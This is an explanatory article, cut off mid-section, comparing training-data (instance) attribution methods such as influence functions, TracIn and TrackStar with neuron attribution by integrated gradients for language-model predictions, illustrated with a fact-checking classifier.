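# Do instance attribution and neuron attribution give consistent explanations of a language model's predictions?

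## What instance attribution and neuron attribution each try to explain

Instance attribution and neuron attribution are two families of methods for explaining why a language model gave a particular output. Instance attribution ranks training examples by how much each one influenced the output. Neuron attribution ranks the model's internal units by how much the output depends on each one. Researchers have mostly developed and studied the two separately. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (Yu, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024), the main direct comparison, concluded that they give different explanations.

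*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), for example, contains 4,568 claims that journalists had fact-checked. Each claim comes with questions and answers that serve as evidence, and with one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherrypicking. One claim is that police in Florida arrested a married couple for selling fake golden tickets to heaven to hundreds of people. Its verdict is "refuted" because the story was an April Fool's joke.

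Yu and colleagues took small language models already trained on general text and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on this dataset. Each model takes the claim followed by the question-answer pairs as input, and a classification layer turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a probability for each verdict. The golden-tickets claim is in the training set, but suppose the researchers had left it out and the fine-tuned model then gave "refuted" a probability of 90 percent for that claim. Why would the model make that prediction?

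An instance attribution method would return a list of training claims. Near the top, the list might include a false story from a satire site about a magazine cover, followed by a few other hoaxes. A neuron attribution method would return a list of units. For example, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland and identified two, neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10.

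### Loss, weights, activations and neurons

A language model computes its predictions using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights (or parameters), which are set during training. For every training example, the training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which for a single label is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the right label. The loss is about 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.11 at *p* = 0.9.

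The gradient of the loss contains one slope per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, for all the examples. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) therefore describes the gradient of one example's loss as the update that example would contribute during training. Strictly, the update is the gradient with its sign reversed, scaled by a step size. Gradient-based instance attribution starts from this gradient, which connects a single example to the weights.

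Once training ends, the model's weights stay the same whichever claim it reads. Its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and a particular input, differ between the golden-tickets claim and the magazine-cover claim. A training example can affect a later prediction only through the weights it helped to set, while neuron attribution leaves the weights unchanged and is based on activations.

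The models in question are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers of the same design. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions in the text, so that the model's state at the end of the evidence can take up something from the claim at the beginning. The MLP then works on each position separately. Dai and colleagues write it, leaving out minor terms, as

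FFN(*H*) = gelu(*H W*₁) *W*₂

where *H* holds the states that enter the MLP, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are weight matrices, and gelu is a fixed function that passes large positive numbers through almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. An MLP neuron is one entry of the intermediate result gelu(*H W*₁). For a single position with state *h*, the activation of neuron *i* is *aᵢ* = gelu(*h* · *kᵢ*), where *kᵢ* is a column of *W*₁, and the output of the MLP is the sum of *aᵢvᵢ* over all neurons, where *vᵢ* is a row of *W*₂. So each neuron responds to a pattern, *kᵢ*, and adds a vector, *vᵢ*, in proportion to how strongly it responds. Dai and colleagues treat these as the keys and values of a memory. Setting *aᵢ* to zero takes exactly *aᵢvᵢ* out of the sum and leaves the rest of that layer's sum as it was.

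Even a small model like BERT-base, which Dai and colleagues studied, has 36,864 MLP neurons, with 3,072 in each of its 12 layers. Attention has no neurons in this sense, so a method that scores only MLP neurons doesn't score anything the model does through attention.

Parametric knowledge is what a model has learned in training and holds in its weights. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) contrasts it with contextual knowledge, which comes from the prompt. In the golden-tickets case, the evidence that the story was a joke is contextual, while the lesson that a joke reported as news deserves the verdict "refuted" would be parametric. The weights may also hold a cruder tendency to answer "refuted", which alone would make a model look fairly competent because 56.8 percent of the claims in AVeriTeC's training set are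 refuted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues explain that journalists tend to pick false or misleading claims to check.

Instance attribution and neuron attribution both try to explain the knowledge stored in a language model's parameters. Instance attribution looks for the training examples that knowledge came from, while neuron attribution looks for the neurons the model uses to apply it. The motivation is partly practical, because someone who wants to correct what a model has learned without retraining it needs to know what it learned and which components are involved.

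### Two counterfactual questions

Most attempts to explain a prediction treat the trained model as fixed. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) instead examined how the model depends on its training data. They asked how a prediction would change if one example had been left out of that data.

In symbols, let θ̂ be the weights that minimise the average loss over all the training examples, and let θ̂₋*z* be the weights that minimise it when the example *z* is missing. The effect of *z* on a test input is then

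*L*(test, θ̂₋*z*) − *L*(test, θ̂)

where *L* is the loss. If the difference is positive, the model does worse on the test input without *z*, so *z* helped. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, read the sign of their scores in the same spirit: a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and a negative one that removing it should raise the confidence.

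Training a model three thousand times to explain one verdict is impractical, so in practice the methods estimate this difference, or a proxy for it, from gradients. They also tend to consider small changes in an example's weight in the training loss. Removing the example is the special case of changing its weight to zero. *Concept Influence* (2026) defines the influence of a training example more generally as the extent to which counting it more or less would change some chosen behaviour of the model, such as the loss on a test input.

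For neuron attribution the counterfactual concerns the finished model. Everything about its training stays as it was, the same claim goes in, and somebody silences one neuron. What does the model predict now? *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the causal effect of a neuron on an answer *y* to an input *x* as

*P*(*y* | *x*, *n* = *ū*) − *P*(*y* | *x*, *n* = 0)

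that is, the probability of the answer when the neuron *n* has its actual activation *ū*, minus the probability when its activation is zero. Here too the exact calculation is expensive, since it takes a separate run of the model for every neuron, and researchers again fall back on estimates from gradients.

The two questions involve quite different interventions. Leaving out a training example can slightly change every weight, and therefore the model's behaviour on every input. Silencing a neuron affects only a single pass through the model and leaves the weights unchanged.

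The two also differ in what can compensate for the loss. Suppose the magazine-cover hoax taught the model something about satire. Fact-checkers relied on showing that the source was satirical for about 3.6 percent of AVeriTeC's training claims, or roughly 110. A model trained without the magazine cover could still learn from the others, so its verdict on the golden tickets might barely change, even if satire as a group matters a great deal to that verdict. When a neuron is silenced, only something already in the trained model can compensate for it. Later layers respond to the changed input, but no weights change.

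Both definitions are somewhat arbitrary. Setting a neuron to zero is a conventional way to turn it off, and another replacement value could give a different effect. The definition of instance attribution assumes that training reaches a minimum, which a large network never quite does. There is also no single "model without this example", because training runs with different random starts generally end with different weights.

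The quantity to explain may also differ. Koh and Liang measure a change in loss, while Dai and colleagues measure a change in probability. This hardly matters for one input and one label, because the loss is −log *p*, so a small change in *p* changes the loss by −1/*p* times as much, and that factor is the same for every item on the list. It does matter when the labels differ. Dai and colleagues attribute the probability of the correct answer, whereas Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov attribute the model's actual prediction, so they explain different things when the model gets a claim wrong.

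### One form, two kinds of list

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that such methods have more in common than their separate histories suggest. Their formal statement is short. A model *f*, trained on *n* examples and made up of *m* components, produces an output *f*(*x*) for an input *x*. An attribution method is a function *g* that assigns scores for that output. Data attribution, their name for instance attribution, gives each training example *j* a score ψ*ⱼ*(*x*). Component attribution gives each component *k* a score γ*ₖ*(*x*), and neuron attribution is the case in which the components are neurons. (Their scheme also covers feature attribution, which scores parts of the input, such as the words of the claim.)

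Instance attribution and neuron attribution often use the same techniques. Researchers can leave out a training example and retrain the model, or disable a component and run the model again. They can use gradients to avoid doing either. They can also fit a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were in the training set, or from which components were left intact. On this view, the two kinds of attribution differ mainly in perspective.

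Instance attribution and neuron attribution seem to share a common form, but Zhang and colleagues note that they compute gradients for different purposes. Instance attribution takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, for a training example and for the test input. Neuron attribution takes the gradient of the answer's probability with respect to an activation, for the test input alone. The common form also doesn't make their results comparable. For the golden-tickets verdict and a model the size of BERT-base, instance attribution produces ψ, a list of about three thousand numbers, one per training claim, and neuron attribution produces γ, a list of 36,864 numbers, one per neuron. No entry in ψ corresponds to an entry in γ, so the two lists can't be correlated.

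Two instance attribution methods don't have this problem, since both score the same examples, but agreement between them can still mean more than one thing. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, separate the correlation between two complete sets of scores (functional alignment) from the similarity of the document representations behind the scores (representational alignment). They also test whether one method's scores can predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher. Two methods could do well on this test and still produce poorly correlated overall rankings. All of these measures require two methods that work with the same documents.

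Comparing influential training examples with important neurons requires converting one into the other. Yu and colleagues do this in both directions. They find the important neurons of the influential examples, and they find the training examples whose important neurons resemble those of the test input. Each conversion adds assumptions that neither original method made.

### What "consistent" could mean

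Zhang and colleagues use "consistency" to mean stability, which is whether a method gives the same scores when run again with a different random seed. Stability matters because an unstable method can hardly agree with another one, but it is a property of a single method. Consistency between instance attribution and neuron attribution could mean at least three things.

The most literal form of consistency is overlap. To measure it, one translates one list into the terms of the other and counts the neurons or training examples that appear on both. Overlap is attractive because it gives a number, but that number depends on the translation and on how far down the lists one counts.

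In another sense, the two explanations are consistent if both lists pass tests by intervention. For neurons, Yu and colleagues test sufficiency (does the prediction stay the same when only the selected neurons remain active?) and comprehensiveness (does it change when the selected neurons are switched off?). For training examples, they fine-tune a model on the selected examples alone and count how many of the original predictions it preserves. These tests compare each list with a model's behaviour, not with the other list. If either of two separate sets of neurons is enough for a model to predict "refuted", two methods could each find one set and both pass the sufficiency test without sharing a single neuron. Two lists could also be identical and both fail. The neuron tests also intervene on the model whose prediction is being explained, while the test of examples trains another one.

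Most people probably take "consistent" to mean that both lists support the same account of why the model answered as it did. For example, the model may have reached the golden-tickets verdict because it had learned that claims which began as jokes are false, and it detected a joke in the evidence. Or it may have learned that lurid stories about arrests usually turn out false, and made little use of the evidence. If the influential examples are mostly satire on all sorts of subjects and the important neurons respond to signs of joking, both explanations support the first account, regardless of how many items the lists share. If the examples are satire but the neurons respond to crime stories, the explanations support different accounts.

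A large overlap wouldn't settle this, because the shared neurons might be active for every claim the model labels "refuted", which would be equally consistent with both accounts.

This sense is hard to apply because neither method delivers an account. Yu and colleagues note that neuron-level results are so fine-grained that people need human-defined concepts to interpret them. Training examples are readable, but a high score doesn't show which property of the example produced it. The magazine-cover hoax, for instance, is a satire, a story about a public figure, a claim about a picture, and a claim labeled "refuted". Someone has to interpret both sets of results before the accounts can agree or disagree. Zhang and colleagues leave it to future research to determine when different kinds of attribution support or contradict one another.

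## How instance attribution ranks training examples

Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out a training example without retraining the model. They come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted them to neural networks. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) reviews the derivation and the approximations that make the method computationally feasible.

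### From one training example to a change in the test loss

Let *R*(θ) be the average loss over the *n* training examples and θ̂ the weights that minimise it. The derivation gives the example *z* a little extra weight, ε, so that training minimises

*R*(θ) + ε *L*(*z*, θ)

At the new minimum the gradient of this sum is zero:

∇*R*(θ) + ε ∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0

When ε is zero, the solution is θ̂. As ε grows the solution moves, and differentiating the equation with respect to ε gives the speed at which it starts to move:

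*H* · dθ/dε + ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

*H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of *R*. It describes the curvature of the training loss, meaning how quickly the slope changes as the weights change.

The dot product of this shift with the gradient of the test loss gives the effect on the test input, which is −∇*L*(test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂) per unit of ε. Removing *z* is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*, so

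*L*(test, θ̂₋*z*) − *L*(test, θ̂) ≈ (1/*n*) ∇*L*(test, θ̂)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ̂)

The left side is the leave-one-out effect defined earlier, which is positive if *z* helped. Zhu and Cangelosi score the effect of giving *z* extra weight instead of removing it, so their scores for helpful examples are negative.

The estimate can be close to the true effect in a model with a single weight. Suppose that weight, θ, is the model's guess at a number, the loss on a number *x* is ½(θ − *x*)², and the training data are ten numbers with an average of 5. Then θ̂ is 5 and *H* is 1. If one of the numbers is 14, its gradient is 5 − 14 = −9, so removing it should shift θ by about −9/10 = −0.9. The other nine numbers average 4, so the true shift is −1. The gap shrinks with more data. The estimate can be much further off for a neural network, because its loss is not exactly quadratic and has more than one minimum.

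### The inverse Hessian

The gradient of *z* gives the direction the example pushes the weights, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they would move. Suppose a model has two weights, and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 0.1 along the second. An example whose gradient is 1 along both would shift the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 10 (per unit of ε). An example therefore has the most influence through weights that the rest of the data barely constrains.

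A model with *p* weights has a Hessian *H* with *p*² entries. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) estimates that storing this matrix for the BERT model used there would take about 12 petabytes. Inverting it would be harder still, and may be impossible, because training usually stops before reaching a minimum and the curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions. The usual remedy is to replace *H* with *G* + λ*I*. *G* is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and λ, the damping, is a small positive number that adds curvature in every direction.

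The damping λ affects the ranking. If λ is very large, *G* has little effect on the inverse, which is close to *I*/λ, and the ranking is nearly the same as ranking by the dot product of the two gradients. If λ is small, directions with little curvature can dominate the ranking.

This calculation needs only the product of the inverse and the test gradient, *v* = (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ ∇*L*(test), not the full inverse. Once *v* is known, scoring each training example takes one gradient and one dot product. Zhu and Cangelosi describe two common ways to find *v*. One is LiSSA, which starts from the test gradient and repeatedly improves its estimate using small batches of data, but it often needs thousands of steps.

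EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses the structure of each layer to approximate the curvature matrix. If a layer multiplies its input *a* by a weight matrix, the gradient for that matrix is the outer product of *a* and the gradient at the layer's output. EK-FAC's simpler predecessor, K-FAC, treats these two vectors as unrelated and ignores curvature between layers. Each layer's curvature matrix then splits into two smaller matrices, one for inputs and one for output gradients, which are easy to invert separately. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full matrix would have about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 10 million in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds (the eigenvectors) but remeasures the curvature along each one from actual gradients.

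Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC has a much smaller error than LiSSA for large models. However, their error bound assumes that EK-FAC's eigenvectors are exact, so it leaves out any error from approximating them.

### Gradient similarity and TracIn

Gradient similarity drops the curvature and scores *z* by ∇*L*(test) · ∇*L*(*z*), which takes little compute. The score also estimates how one more training step on *z* would affect the test loss. A step of size η moves the weights by −η∇*L*(*z*), which lowers the test loss by about η times the score.

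TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies the same idea to the course of training. It computes the product at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results, each weighted by the learning rate η*c* at that point:

Σ*c* η*c* ∇*L*(test, θ*c*) · ∇*L*(*z*, θ*c*)

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a question about credit rather than a counterfactual question. The two differ when training examples are redundant, as the satirical stories may be. TracIn can give each story partial credit for what the model learned, even if leaving out any one of them would have made little difference.

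### When only the last layer counts

Even with these shortcuts, using all the weights takes a lot of computation. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' experiments, computing influence functions took about five minutes per test input for the top five layers of a BERT-based classifier, and less than a hundredth of a second for only the final linear layer. Yu and colleagues also use only the classification layer, for both influence functions and gradient similarity.

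This choice greatly limits what the score can depend on. The classification layer computes its probabilities by multiplying the last token's hidden state *h* by a weight matrix *W*. For cross-entropy loss, the gradient at the output of this layer is the error *e*, a vector of the predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the right label. The gradient for *W* is the outer product *e hᵀ*, and the dot product of two such matrices splits into two factors:

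(*e*test · *e*train) × (*h*test · *h*train)

The first factor is large when the model makes large errors of the same kind on both inputs, and the second is large when the model represents the two inputs similarly.

Suppose the model gives "refuted" and "supported" a probability of 0.5 each on a test claim, and "refuted" is the label to explain. The model's error is then −0.5 for "refuted" and +0.5 for "supported". Two training claims, A and B, are both labeled "refuted". The model has learned A well and gives "refuted" a probability of 0.98, so its errors on A are −0.02 and +0.02. On B it gives "refuted" a probability of only 0.4, so its errors are −0.6 and +0.6.

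| Training claim | Probability of the right label | Error product | Hidden similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

B's score is ten times A's, although A's hidden state is three times as similar to that of the test claim. B would also outrank A for many other test claims, because its large error is a factor in every score. A few training examples with high loss can therefore dominate the lists for very different inputs. Pezeshkpour and colleagues observed this with influence functions, and Yu and colleagues found the same few examples recurring in several of their settings.

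The score still has two factors when curvature is included under the K-FAC approximation. The inverse curvature matrix splits in the same way, so the score becomes a reweighted error product times a reweighted hidden similarity. Dividing each gradient by its length changes the ranking more, because it turns the dot product into a cosine. If all the hidden states have length 1, A then scores 0.9 and B scores 0.3, because the size of the errors cancels out, leaving only their direction.

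Normalising changes what the ranking measures. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) explain that it favours examples whose effect on the test input is large relative to their effect on the loss overall. An example that strongly influences everything, including the test input, therefore ranks lower.

The last-layer score contains no gradient for any MLP weight, which may be the more important restriction for a comparison with neuron attribution. MLP neurons affect the score only through the hidden state they help compute. Two training claims could activate quite different neurons but produce similar hidden states, and if their errors were also the same, last-layer attribution would give them similar scores.

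### The cancellation effect

Some evidence also suggests that late layers are a poor place to measure influence. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) argued in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* that different examples use much the same "shared logic" in these layers, so their gradients involve the same weights and often pull in opposite directions. Each example appears to have a large influence, but the influences mostly cancel and the weights hardly move. They measured this cancellation by adding up the gradient sizes over all examples, multiplying by the learning rate, and dividing by how far the weights moved in training, so a higher ratio means more cancellation.

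In a small convolutional network that sorted news stories into four classes, the ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. The average cosine between the gradients of two examples rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last. The ratio was worst for the bias terms (constants added regardless of the input), at 16,789 compared with 2,555 for the other weights. Only 102 of the parameters were biases, but leaving them out of the calculation clearly improved the scores.

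Yeh and colleagues tested each version of TracIn by removing the training examples it ranked as most helpful and retraining the network. Removing the examples ranked highest by the first-layer version lowered the network's score for the correct class by 0.077 on average, compared with 0.016 for the last-layer version.

They therefore proposed TracIn-WE, which uses only the gradients of the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the input. In the same kind of test on BERT models, removing the examples TracIn-WE chose lowered the score by an average of 0.100 for classifying toxic comments and 0.166 for news, against 0.013 and 0.021 for last-layer TracIn. On MNLI, a dataset where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, removing last-layer TracIn's choices slightly raised the score, while removing those of a faster TracIn-WE variant lowered it by 0.198.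 TracIn-WE's advantage on toxic comments was smaller with RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT. Removing its choices lowered the score by 0.030, while removing last-layer TracIn's raised it by 0.001.

Word embeddings work well even though the score adds up contributions only from words that both texts contain. The gradient of an embedding passes back through every layer above it, so it reflects how the model used the word in context. In one test, "not" contributed 0.34 to the similarity of two sentence pairs that both used it to deny something, and −0.05 when one of them used it in "not only". Texts with no content words in common still share the markers for the beginning and end of the input, which carry information about the whole text.

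TracIn-WE can also show which words produced a score. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, a non-toxic training comment contains both "too lazy" and "end it". For one toxic test comment, "lazy" accounts for −7.6 of the total score of −9.2, while for another, "end" accounts for −3.12 of −3.45. The same training example can therefore matter to two predictions because of different words, which a plain list of examples wouldn't show.

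Yeh and colleagues caution that their analysis of the last layer may not apply to text generation, or to models in which only that layer is fine-tuned. Yu and colleagues use classifiers, which is closer to the setting Yeh and colleagues tested, but their models are different and mostly larger. They justify using only the last layer by citing Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who found that it gives much the same ranking as a calculation over more of the model. But Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared the last layer with the top five layers of BERT, so their result shows that late layers give similar rankings to each other. They didn't test whether those rankings match the ones from early layers, where Yeh and colleagues found the better scores.

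### How far the methods agree with each other

Pezeshkpour and colleagues compared rankings from several gradient-based methods with those from retrieval, which ranks training examples by how close their hidden states are to the test input's. They fine-tuned BERT on movie reviews and on MNLI, then calculated rank correlations between the methods' scores for 500 training examples, averaged over 100 test inputs.

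Influence functions and gradient similarity ranked training examples similarly, and their normalised versions also resembled each other. The Hessian, which takes the most compute to calculate, made little difference to the rankings. Rankings from gradient methods correlated only modestly with those from retrieval. Instance attribution methods can therefore disagree with one another, whether or not they agree with neuron attribution.

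The methods that agreed less well weren't clearly worse, because which method did better depended on how many examples were removed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed each method's top-ranked examples on MNLI and retrained the model. Removing the top 50 examples found by retrieval lowered the predicted probability by 0.088 to 0.106, depending on the measure of similarity. Removing the top 50 found by influence functions lowered it by 0.042, hardly more than removing random examples (0.039). With 500 examples removed, the drop was 0.407 for influence functions and at most 0.306 for retrieval.

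Another of their tests checked whether the methods could find a known cause of errors. Models trained on MNLI tend to conclude that one sentence follows from another when the two share many words. For test pairs on which the model made this mistake, a good method should return training pairs with high word overlap. The average overlap was 0.40 for random training pairs and 0.43 for the top examples from influence functions and gradient similarity. The normalised versions of these methods averaged 0.55, about the same as retrieval by cosine similarity (0.56).

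The last-layer formula explains most of this pattern. For this test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues merged the labels into two and used only the final layer. With two labels, every error vector points in one of two opposite directions. Once the gradients are normalised to length 1, the errors contribute only a plus or minus sign, so among training examples with the same label, the score is the cosine between hidden states (leaving aside the bias term). This makes the normalised gradient method nearly the same as retrieval. Without normalisation, the size of the errors also affects the score, so high-loss examples rank higher.

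### Different training runs

All of these scores are computed from one set of trained weights. Training again on the same data, with a different random initialization and the examples in a different order, would generally produce different scores. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each trained model as a draw from a distribution and defines an example's influence as the change in that distribution when the example is left out of training.

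Influence conventionally means how much removing a training example changes the average prediction across training runs. But removing an example can also change how much predictions vary between runs. In a small regression problem, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run, which a ranking by average effect would have missed.

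This also casts doubt on a common criticism of influence functions. Earlier studies often found little agreement between the functions' estimates and the results of leaving out one example and retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues think this comparison is mostly noisy, because removing one example among thousands changes the distribution so little that it takes many runs to separate the effect from chance. A mismatch with a single retrained model is therefore weak evidence against the method.

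Mlodozeniec and colleagues also offer a better justification for using influence functions on neural networks. The classical derivation assumes that the training loss has one minimum and that training finds it. An alternative, unrolled differentiation, follows the training steps and calculates how the final weights depend on the weight given to one example in the loss. The researchers prove that if training settles into a local minimum, and under some further conditions, this calculation converges to the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. On a regression task that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 90 percent late in training.

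The experiments used small networks, mainly on the concrete data and on images of handwritten digits, so they don't show how much rankings vary between runs of a language model. The distinction between a single run and the average over many runs still matters for a comparison with neuron attribution, which always concerns one trained model. A training example may affect the average but have had little effect in the run that produced that model.

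### Why an influential example need not state the fact

In 2022, Akyürek and colleagues built a benchmark on the natural expectation that when a model completes a factual statement correctly, the most influential training examples will state the fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, each annotated with the facts it expresses. For facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, they checked whether attribution methods could find the sentences that expressed them.

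Akyürek and colleagues used BM25 as a baseline. BM25 is a standard search method that counts the words two texts share, gives rare words more weight and does not use the model. They scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, so a score of 1 means a correct sentence always comes first. BM25 scored 0.78, while TracIn scored 0.49 with checkpoints from fine-tuning and 0.62 with checkpoints from the original training. The researchers had helped the attribution methods considerably by tuning their settings and having them rank only a few hundred candidates that always included the correct sentences.

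One explanation is saturation. If the model almost knew a fact before fine-tuning, its loss on the fact was already low, so the gradients were small and there was little influence to detect. To rule this out, Akyürek and colleagues invented facts about entities with names like "entity-3300", and varied the names so that counting shared words would help less. On these facts, TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. So the gradient method could find the source of a fact when the model had only one place to learn it from.

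*TRAK* (2023), which introduced a gradient-based method of the same name, also used the benchmark with real facts. A year later, Chang and colleagues studied pretraining rather than fine-tuning. Pretraining is the first and much larger stage of training, in which a language model learns from general text. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million passages from the web, and searched all of it for the passages that influenced the model's answers to 5,415 factual prompts.

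Small tests poorly predicted performance at this scale. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 distractors per fact to 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

Their own method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, corrects it for curvature, reduces the components shared by all the factual prompts, and scales it to length 1. The scaling mattered most. On C4, an unscaled dot product of gradients reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.003, because long, irrelevant passages with large gradients ranked highest. Scaling the gradients, which turns the dot product into a cosine, raised this to 0.252, and the full method reached 0.338.

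BM25 still did far better at finding passages that state the fact, scoring 0.687. But Chang and colleagues also measured influence directly, by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer. The probability rose by an average of 2.11 percent for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.83 percent for BM25's. In the search of Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 percent, more than even the sentences annotated as stating the fact, which raised it by 0.52 percent.

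This test suits gradient methods because it measures almost exactly what a gradient product estimates, the effect of one more training step. The test applies that step to the already trained model. If the model learned a fact from a sentence long ago, training on that sentence again may have little effect, which would make it look unimportant. The results therefore show that the passages stating a fact aren't necessarily the ones that influence a prediction, but they don't establish where the model originally learned the fact.

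The passages suggest several reasons for the gap. Many make an answer more likely in general, and 62 percent of TrackStar's passages contained at least part of the name of the correct answer. Others match part of the subject. When the model correctly completed a prompt about where the Ethiopian Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage for its answer, "Addis Ababa", was about a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may fall back on associations between names and places when it doesn't know the person. Other passages support the answer indirectly. For example, the information that someone was born in Amsterdam helps the model guess that his native language was Dutch. A few results were noise, such as a podcast about comics retrieved for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit.

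A fact-checking model could behave similarly. A training claim labeled "refuted" can make the model more likely to predict "refuted" in general, and therefore for the golden-tickets story, even if the claim has nothing to do with jokes or Florida. A high attribution rank for that claim would be correct, even though a reader would see no connection to the story.

Influential passages stated the facts more often as Chang and colleagues' models grew and trained for longer. With the largest model, TrackStar ranked a passage that supported the fact among its top ten for 51.5 percent of the prompts. For wrong answers the proportion was 28.5 percent, but many of those answers were true even though the dataset expected a different one. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset expected "comedian", and the top passage described him as both.

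## How neuron attribution ranks neurons

Yu and colleagues score neurons with integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017 to measure how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output. Dai and colleagues had already adapted the method to MLP neurons to find the ones associated with individual facts.

### Integrated gradients for one neuron

The simplest gradient-based score is the slope of the answer's probability with respect to the neuron's activation. This slope can be near zero for an important neuron if raising its activation further would barely change the probability. Suppose the probability of "refuted" rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 as a neuron's activation goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 0.9. At an activation of 2, the slope is zero, even though setting the activation to 0 would lower the probability to 0.5.

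Integrated gradients instead adds up the slopes along the way from zero to the actual activation. For a neuron *i* with activation *āᵢ*, Dai and colleagues define the score as

Attr(*i*) = *āᵢ* ∫₀¹ ∂*P*(α*āᵢ*)/∂*aᵢ* dα

where *P*(α*āᵢ*) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has only a fraction α of its actual activation. In the example, the slope is 0.4 along the first half of the path and zero along the second. The average slope is 0.2, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives a score of 0.4, which is the whole rise from 0.5 to 0.9.

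Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a Riemann sum. They average the slope at 20 evenly spaced points and multiply the result by the activation. With a single point, at the actual activation, the formula becomes gradient × activation, which takes less compute but would give a score of zero in the example. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) describes gradient × activation as a first-order measure of sensitivity.

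If only one neuron changes along the path, the exact integral is *P*(*āᵢ*) − *P*(0), the ablation effect defined earlier, and there is no reason to calculate 20 gradients instead of silencing the neuron once. Gradients save time only when many neurons are scaled together, so that a single pass through the model gives the slopes for all of them. The formula describes one neuron, but the running time suggests that Dai and colleagues scaled many at once. Their calculation took 13.3 seconds on average, whereas treating BERT-base's 36,864 neurons separately, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million passes per fact.

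Using zero as the baseline is also a choice. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the baseline as an input that represents the absence of features, and an inactive neuron seems to fit that description. But a neuron whose activation is zero always scores zero, because the formula multiplies by the activation. For example, a neuron might be active for most claims from reliable sources and inactive for the golden-tickets claim. Its inactivity could be one of the reasons for the verdict, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline wouldn't detect it.

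A high score on one prompt may also reflect the prompt's wording or grammar. Dai and colleagues therefore expressed each fact in several ways, using about nine templates per relation (such as "capital of") on average. For each prompt they kept the neurons that scored more than 20 percent of the highest score, then discarded those that didn't recur across most of the prompts. The required share started at 70 percent, and they adjusted it until the facts in each relation averaged two to five neurons. The result was an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but this is weak evidence that facts involve only a handful of neurons, because they chose the two-to-five range in advance.

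*One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024) extends this kind of filtering to several languages and estimates how uncertain each neuron's score is across queries and languages. Yu and colleagues rank neurons separately for each input, so their list for a claim may include neurons that respond to how the claim is worded.

### Two neurons that can replace each other

If a model has two neurons with activations *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1 and its output is min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), either neuron alone is enough to produce the full output of 1.

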